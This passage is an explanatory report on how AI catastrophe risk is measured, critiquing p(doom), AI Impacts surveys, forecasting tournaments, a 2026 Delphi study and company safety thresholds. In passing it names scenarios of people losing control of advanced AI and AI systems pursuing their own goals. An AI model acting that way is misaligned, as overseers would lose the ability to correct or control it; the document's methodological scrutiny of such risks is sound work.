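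The definition has odd results for partial losses. If "most" means more than half, an event that removes 51% of expected value is an existential catastrophe, but one that removes 49% is not. Two events that each remove 40% of the remaining value would together remove 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), although neither would count alone. The death toll alone doesn't determine whether an event counts either. A disaster that killed 800 million people might not qualify if humanity was sure to recover fully, while the comfortable disempowerment in Barnard's example would qualify for anyone who thinks it wastes 99.99% of the future's value.

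In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano as a historical example of an existential catastrophe, saying that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. Another doubted that it had caused the loss of most expected value. That depends on how much the eruption reduced humanity's chance of a good future, as judged at the time. A reduction of two-thirds would make it an existential catastrophe from which humanity happened to recover, while a reduction of a tenth would make it a near miss.

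Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points to a further difficulty in working out how much expected value an event destroys. The obvious method, which is to assume that the event has happened and update every probability accordingly, also counts what the event reveals about the world. News of a small war, for example, might reveal that humanity is more warlike than people had thought, which would lower expected value on top of any damage the war did. Greaves favours imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world without the event to the most similar world with it. This comes closer to isolating the event's own effects. Few people who give a p(doom) are likely to have done any such calculation, so the expected-value definition is more useful for clarifying the concept than for interpreting their figures.

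The AI researcher Samuel Marks has used the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes are similarly bad. People have to answer that, by judging severity, before they can estimate a probability. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" when talking only about extinction.

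### Ambiguity and unreliability

King argues that people who want to reduce AI risk should stop using the term p(doom). The term leaves both the outcome and the deadline open. P(doom) can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years or within 80–200 years, and one podcaster apparently uses it for any time in the future. It can also be conditional on somebody building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2040, and a 50% chance of doom by then if AGI arrives, can report a p(doom) of 50% or, if doom requires AGI, 10% (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

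A figure may also depend on what people do about the risk. *What is "p(doom)"?*, a page from an AI safety FAQ, reports Michael Nielsen's complaint that people in the industry treat the probability as fixed regardless of their own choices. A reader of one critical essay made a similar point with asteroids. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened Earth, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but only because of their work, so it would be a mistake to cite the low figure as a reason to stop.

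Forecasters can fix these problems by stating the outcome, the deadline and the conditions. But clearer definitions would not answer the objection that Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

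An inductive estimate comes from past cases. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of similar drivers. People have suggested comparing AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate comes from a reliable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, for example, and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

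That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Shendruk similarly calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor note that even in a months-long forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times as high as low estimates from expert forecasters.

A good track record is normally a reason to trust a forecaster's hunches, except about rare events, where it offers little help. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event, but G never reports anything below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of G's forecasts are wrong that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that F is better under the logarithmic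 score, a common scoring rule. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of their range. This argument is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.0001%, they get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range, but it is also the correct figure for calculating expected harm.

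Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number without evidence behind it cannot provide one. Officials may also not know how to interpret the number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would keep that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They do not object to such forecasts in academic work, and they support forecasts of AI's economic effects and technical milestones. They want governments to choose policies that do well across a range of risk estimates and still help if the risk is negligible.

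Their case against relying on one number is strong, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens this claim too. Someone can know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but they need evidence for that, and the unreliability of p(doom) doesn't provide any. The same reader thought that a policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

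Cosmos Institute complains more generally that no outcome could prove a p(doom) of 30% wrong. If humanity survives, survival was the 70% case. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of them, so we can check whether it rained after about 30%. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way. Kaplan and Garrick's lottery basket gives a meaning to a probability for an unprecedented event but does not make that probability accurate.

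### What the number is good for

Defenders of p(doom) mostly value it as a quick way to find out where people disagree. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that one person who says "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% and another a risk below 20%. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking staff at a leading AI company for their figure and using it to choose the next topic. If someone said less than 1%, the conversation would turn to the basic arguments about AI risk, and if they said 80%, to what a person in their job should do. The same essay concedes that people mean different things by the term and doesn't recommend spreading it.

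This defence is sound as long as people go on to ask what the other person means by doom. Alice and Bob would have found their mistake quickly if either had asked, but someone reading a list of figures in a newspaper can't. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to publish forecasts about the next few years, but a much weaker reason to publish forecasts of extinction.

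A better argument for a single probability is that the severity of extinction is almost fixed. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation uses only the change in probability and the world's population. Similarly, considering only the effect on extinction, a policy that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% does ten times as much good as one that cuts it to 9.9%. This is true however bad extinction is, because its severity is the same for both policies.

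The severity of extinction no longer cancels out when extinction is compared with something else. To choose between preventing extinction and preventing a pandemic that would kill 2 million people, a government has to say how bad each would be. Counting only people alive today gives about 8 billion deaths for extinction, but counting everyone who might otherwise have lived gives a vastly larger loss, so even a tiny probability of extinction could dominate the decision. People also disagree about what would follow extinction, which can affect how bad they think it would be. A commenter on Barnard's post regarded replacement by mindless machines as a cosmic tragedy but thought replacement by conscious ones was "maybe not so bad".

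Specifying the severity doesn't make the probability more reliable either. If estimates of the chance of extinction differ a hundredfold, so do the expected deaths. Gowers's figure of eight million lives also depends on the initial risk being at least 0.1%, since nobody can cut a smaller risk by 0.1 percentage points.

For people who want to keep using numbers, Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of several sizes. The smallest cause a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths, and the largest kill a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Each estimate has a stated severity and deadline, and the smaller disasters may happen often enough to test the forecasts. But F and G would have almost identical records on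 those too, so accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would be only weak evidence that the forecasts of the largest are accurate.

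## What have surveys of AI experts measured?

Everyone who takes a survey answers a question with the same wording, which fixes one problem with p(doom). But if the wording doesn't specify how severe an outcome must be to count, the answers are hard to interpret no matter how many people respond.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, changing the questions very little. One question tells them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the average answers from 2022, which add up to 99% because of rounding:

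| Long-run effect on humanity | Average probability, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% |
| On balance bad | 17% |
| More or less neutral | 18% |
| On balance good | 26% |
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% |

The median probability that researchers gave the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average was higher in 2022 because a minority of researchers were very worried, with 9% of respondents giving that outcome a probability of at least 50%.

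The five outcomes are ranked by how good or bad they are, so each answer gives a rough distribution over severity, which is more information than a p(doom) gives. But no outcome is defined by a minimum level of harm. Someone who imagined a war that killed a billion people could reasonably call it "extremely bad", or only "on balance bad" because humanity would survive.

To find out whether people who chose the worst outcome had extinction in mind, AI Impacts added two questions in 2022 and a third in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 results. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each was assigned one of the three questions at random. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species",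 but they differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause and deadline | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts guessed in 2022, from the similar medians, that much of the "extremely bad" category was for disasters on the scale of extinction. Similar medians are weak evidence for this, because people can give the same number to different outcomes. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, was more cautious in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025. Grace wrote that the questions don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some researchers wrote in about other outcomes. But headlines in January 2024 had already announced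 a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Grace also wrote that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 survey answers as its benchmark.

### A narrower question with a higher median

The second question in the table covers only extinction caused by people losing control of AI, while the first covers extinction caused by AI advances in any way. The second probability therefore cannot be higher, yet its median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions, but two random groups of researchers should not differ in this direction.

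The medians for the two questions differ partly because people like round numbers. In 2023, about 47% of those who saw the broad question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% for the narrow one. The median is the middle answer, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to move it from 5% to the next popular answer, 10%.

The means also differ, by 3.2 percentage points. With groups of this size, that is about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The narrow question mentions a mechanism, loss of control, and may have brought to mind a scenario that the broad question did not. If so, the wording raised respondents' probability estimates even though it described a smaller set of events.

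A less noticed oddity is that in 2023 the worst of the five outcomes, "extremely bad", got a mean probability of 9%, while the extinction questions got 14–19%. The first figure should be at least as high as the others, because extinction would presumably count as "extremely bad", as would permanent disempowerment for most people. The question about the five outcomes also assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should have raised its figure further.

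Dividing 100% among five outcomes may encourage people to leave less for the worst one. Some people may also think severe disempowerment would be good, as a reader of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested, so they could give it a high probability in one question and still put little on "extremely bad" in the other. We cannot separate these two effects using the survey, because it had no question about how bad people thought disempowerment would be.

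In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, and 86% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Here too, Grace and colleagues noted that a scenario might worry people because it was especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that they could not tell which from their data.

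### Is the framing alarmist?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume a technology that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

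The complaint about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes. Its answers are conditional, like a p(doom) that assumes AGI will be built. If such machines might never exist, a newspaper that left out the condition would overstate the risk. But the three extinction questions don't contain the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The FAQ addresses the related criticism that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

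That last result is good evidence that activists did not dominate the sample, but it also supports another of Dietterich's objections, that most people who answer such surveys have not done a careful risk analysis. One of the options Grace counted as little thought was "I can't remember thinking about this," and people who chose it gave their estimate on the spot.

The format in which people answer can affect their estimates even more than the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary way. Grace points out that this result has appeared only once, and that someone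 who meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. AI researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher figures. These points suggest that the researchers meant 5%, but they don't show that 5% is accurate.

Different groups also give very different answers to almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first extinction question to people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The organizers had replaced the blank space with answer bands and added a note to the question, so the choice of audience may not explain the whole difference. The 2026 study of language models put the original question to 241 models from 33 developers and got an answer of 10%. The models' training data probably included news of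 the survey, so this is hardly independent evidence.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, usually states the outcome and the deadline more exactly. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on AI and other risks. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

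The tournament separated extinction from "catastrophe", which meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Both groups answered the same question, so at least some of this eightfold gap comes from differences between the groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Inviting only the concerned group would therefore have produced an estimate more than 160 times as high as inviting only the sceptics.

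The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, several times a year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for two levels of harm. The lower level was an event caused by AI that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. The higher level was again the death of more than 10% of humanity, and the experts estimated it for two scenarios:

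| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the same weeks, the same panel gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster by 2050 using one minimum severity and 1–5% using the other. From these answers, a journalist could write either "experts expect an AI disaster" or "experts think an AI disaster is very unlikely".

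Combining the two rows into one forecast would require the probability of each scenario. The 23% that an earlier LEAP report gave for rapid progress by 2030 was not such a probability, as commenters on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out. The question had asked panellists to predict how their colleagues would describe the state of AI in 2030. The institute corrected the report in November 2025 to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

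The Forecasting Research Institute separated probability from severity most clearly in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. For that paper, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again assuming that language models had reached certain abilities, or that governments and companies had introduced certain safeguards. The death threshold and the year stayed the same, so any change in their answers was a change in probability.

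### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure both the probability and the severity of harm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

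The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

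| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

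The other eight included damage to infrastructure and the environment, loss of privacy, and harm to democracy. Harm to democracy counted as catastrophic if democracy collapsed globally or authoritarian rule became permanent.

Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments carry on as they are, without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short on purpose, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

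| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

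Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks are likely to occur together, and some overlap by definition. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities that make mass harm possible. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both, so adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

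### Three risks with a mean severity of 3.49

Three risks in the table have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. To calculate the mean, the researchers multiply each level by its probability and add the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the study's data, gives an example with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic:

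0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

As with the expected harm of systems A, B and C, very different distributions can have the same mean. A risk that is equally likely to turn out substantial or severe, and can never be catastrophic, has a mean severity of 3.5. So does a risk with a 62.5% chance of catastrophe and a 37.5% chance of negligible harm (0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 1). A government might handle the first with insurance and ordinary regulation, but do almost anything to prevent the second.

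The difference between the study's three risks is much smaller and uncertain. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing one another) about five percentage points lower than for the other two risks, but the 95% intervals overlap. If the gap is real, the experts must have offset it by giving competitive dynamics more probability at other fairly high severity levels.

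The mean also treats the levels as evenly spaced. A shift of ten percentage points from negligible to minor raises it by 0.1, and so does a shift of ten points from severe to catastrophic. The first could mean a loss of a few thousand dollars more, and the second a loss of at least $90 billion more. On an ordinal scale like this one, other increasing numbers would be just as legitimate. If catastrophic harm counted as 10 instead of 5, the means would be:

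| Risk | Catastrophic = 5 | Catastrophic = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 4.57 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 4.54 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 4.37 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| False information | 3.44 | 4.08 |

Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first place to fourth, behind power centralization, even though the experts' answers are the same. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, it is a poor guide to which risk should get more money.

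The two invented risks with the same mean of 3.5 differ even more when their losses are measured in money. If a negligible loss counts as nothing, a substantial one as $10 million, a severe one as $1 billion and a catastrophic one as $100 billion, the first risk has an expected loss of about $0.5 billion. The second has an expected loss of $62.5 billion, more than 120 times as much.

MIT FutureTech's chart adds to the problem by plotting this mean, labelled "expected severity", against the chance of substantial or worse harm, as if one axis showed severity and the other likelihood. Both values come from the same 100 points, so a risk that becomes less likely to cause serious harm moves down the likelihood axis and left on the severity axis, even if the harm would be just as bad when it happened.

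For the same reason, the mean is a poor measure of progress. Mitigations lowered it by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the risk, but they cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and the chance from competitive dynamics by more than half. Saeri and colleagues also publish the experts' full distributions, which are the study's best data because readers can use them to calculate the chance of reaching any level on the scale.

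### A million deaths or $100 billion

The chance of catastrophe avoids the averaging problem, but it depends on a severity threshold that very different outcomes can meet. More than a million deaths count as catastrophic, and so does a financial loss of $100 billion. If these were equally bad, each death would be as bad as losing $100,000.

Governments use a much higher figure when they decide what to spend on safety. The value of a statistical life is the amount that people together would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. US government agencies use figures somewhat above that. At $10 million per life:

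1 million deaths = 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 trillion

$100 billion = 10,000 deaths

The floor for deaths is therefore about 100 times as high as the floor for money. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would be "severe", but a purely financial loss of the same value would be "catastrophic". The value of a statistical life is meant for small changes in risk, so applying it to a million deaths at once gives only a rough estimate. That estimate may well understate how bad such a disaster would be, in which case the two floors are even further apart.

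LEAP's lower level of harm pairs $100 billion with only 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. The Delphi study uses the same dollar figure with 20,000 times as many deaths. The organizers may not have meant either pair as an exchange rate, but anyone who compares the probabilities needs to know which kind of harm the experts had in mind.

Written comments in the Delphi study suggest that many experts were not thinking of deaths. One expert, discussing disinformation, used the column on democratic norms. Another, discussing false information, reasoned that scams already cost Australia about $10 billion a year and that the worldwide cost was far above "the catastrophic $20B level", though the actual floor was $100 billion. The same expert doubted that anyone could keep the cost of misinformation below $100 billion over five years. This expert was adding up many small losses to reach the floor,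 while an expert on weapons might apply it to a single attack.

Experts also wondered what to compare the harm with. One gave the example of a formula hospitals use to estimate kidney function, which overestimates it in some groups of patients. Those patients are then less likely to receive transplants, and some die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or only the difference from what would happen without the formula, when some patients might not be tested at all.

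The financial scale also has a gap between its severe and catastrophic levels. The researchers first set the catastrophic floor at $10 billion, where the severe level ended. Six experts who tried out the survey thought this was too low, and estimates of the damage from some existing risks, such as cybercrime, were already higher. The researchers raised the floor to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. Property damage has the same gap. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it down to severe or up to catastrophic, and readers can't tell from the published probabilities how often either happened.

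Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring. They could have closed the gap without adding a level by extending the severe level to $100 billion.

Press coverage of the results left out these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". The experts' figure also includes financial losses that involve no deaths.

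For comparison, Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people within ten years. They counted four such pandemics in the past century, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS. If the Delphi study's 21.5% over five years referred only to deaths, AI's dangerous capabilities would be about twice as likely as natural pandemics to kill a million people in any given year. Some of the experts may believe that, but the study doesn't show that they do.

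### Comparing the Delphi study with the tournament

Saeri and colleagues compare their Delphi study with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and a related study, where estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest estimate in the Delphi study, 21.5%, is about 60 to 2,000 times as large. To explain the gap, they point to the minimum death toll that counted as a catastrophe, which was a million in their study and about 800 million in the tournament.

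The floor could in principle explain the whole gap. It is 800 times as high in the tournament, or almost three successive tenfold increases. If every tenfold increase in the death toll made a disaster about four times less likely, 21.5% at a million deaths would become 0.35% at 800 million. If it made a disaster about 14 times less likely, the result would be 0.01%. Neither rate is absurd for a heavy-tailed risk. But this assumes that the 21.5% is a probability of a million deaths, and the two studies differ in other ways:

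| | Delphi study | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm of another kind | Death of more than 10% of humanity |
| Participants | AI risk specialists, rating risks in their own fields | Superforecasters and experts on several risks |
| Date | September to November 2025 | June to October 2022 |
| Question | Divide 100 points among five levels | Give the probability of a stated event |
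| Cause | One of 24 risks, under business as usual | AI in general |
| Reported answer | Mean | Median |

Some of these differences probably raised the Delphi figures. Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. These specialists also rated the risks they had chosen to study. Asking people to spread points over five levels may lead them to put a few on every level, including the worst. Using means instead of medians can also raise the figures. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the first extinction question was more than three times the median.

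Two differences should have had the opposite effect, making the Delphi figures lower, other things being equal. Each Delphi figure covers only one kind of AI risk, while the tournament's figure covers all of them, and the Delphi period is about three years shorter.

LEAP's experts answered in 2026, after the Delphi study, and still gave only a 0.08–1% chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2030. The time that has passed since 2022 therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

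LEAP's estimate for a lower level of harm can be used to check the Delphi study's figures. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. A single AI disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet LEAP's definition, so a group with consistent views should rate LEAP's event at least as likely as the Delphi study's. Yet the Delphi experts gave a single one of their 24 risks a higher probability, 21.5%.

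The floor can't explain that result, because LEAP's floor is lower for deaths and the same for money. Either the two groups of experts disagree about AI, or the Delphi experts counted harms that LEAP's definition leaves out, such as damage to democracy or losses that build up over several years. Researchers could find out which by asking one panel about the same kind of harm at several floors, such as a thousand, a million and 800 million deaths, and asking about money separately.

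## What do AI companies' safety thresholds and tests measure?

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before experts agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Many of them test what the model can do and compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised extra safeguards. A risk threshold would instead limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example: the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to do a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They found that companies had begun to set capability thresholds but did not seem to have clear limits on risk.

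Older industries have safety limits that specify an outcome, a probability and a period. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

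At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company could choose what to base its thresholds on, such as capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place.

### From a test score to a loss

A model's score on a hacking test is several steps away from any damage, and each step needs its own evidence.

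| Step | Question | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the score reflect what the model can do outside the test? | Capability tests |
| Attempt | Will somebody with access to the model try to do harm with it? | Crime reports, intelligence, tests of the model's safeguards |
| Success | Will the attempt get past real defences? | Records of attacks and, in part, capability tests |
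| Loss | How much damage will a successful attempt do? | Past incidents, insurance claims |

For attacks of one kind, the last three steps combine into an expected harm:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only as far as the defences in the test resemble real ones. Suppose a test correctly shows that a model can break into a typical company's network in 20% of attempts. If criminals make 50 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If they make 5,000 attempts a year and each success costs $20 million, the expected loss is $20 billion a year, which is 2,000 times as much for the same test score.

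Capability can also change the other two terms. When break-ins become easier, more people may try them, and attackers with a better model may pick more valuable targets. A test provides some evidence about these effects but doesn't measure them.

Some rules start with a compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model. This is even further removed from the loss, and Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend it only as a first filter, a role it suits because developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it early in a model's development.

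### What the thresholds leave to words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prepare for capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm" in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the framework sets a numerical minimum for severity. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two thresholds, High and Critical, and what the company must do when a model reaches them.

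| Part of the framework | What fixes severity | What stands in for probability |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | The definition of severe harm | The model "could amplify existing pathways" to it |
| Critical capability | The same definition | The model "could introduce unprecedented new pathways" to it |
| Safeguards | The same definition | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

"High" and "Critical" refer to the same severe harm, but a "High" model makes an existing route to it easier, while a "Critical" model opens a new one. The labels therefore don't mark two levels of severity or probability, although they sound as if they do. A model that opened a new route nobody wanted to use might be less dangerous than one that made a popular route easier.

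The word "could" also sets no minimum probability. It covers both a one-in-ten and a one-in-ten-million chance, so two people can agree that a model has crossed the threshold while their estimates of the probability of harm differ by a factor of a million. "Sufficiently" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much remaining risk OpenAI would accept.

Other companies have used similar language. Koessler and colleagues quote Google's 2018 AI principles, which ruled out applications likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a "material risk" of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits "substantially" outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider this a very vague risk threshold. The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mapped specific capabilities to specific safety measures. Outsiders can see from it what the company will do when a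 model reaches a given capability level, but they still have to work out for themselves how likely harm would be afterwards.

### How the frameworks score

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, each with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

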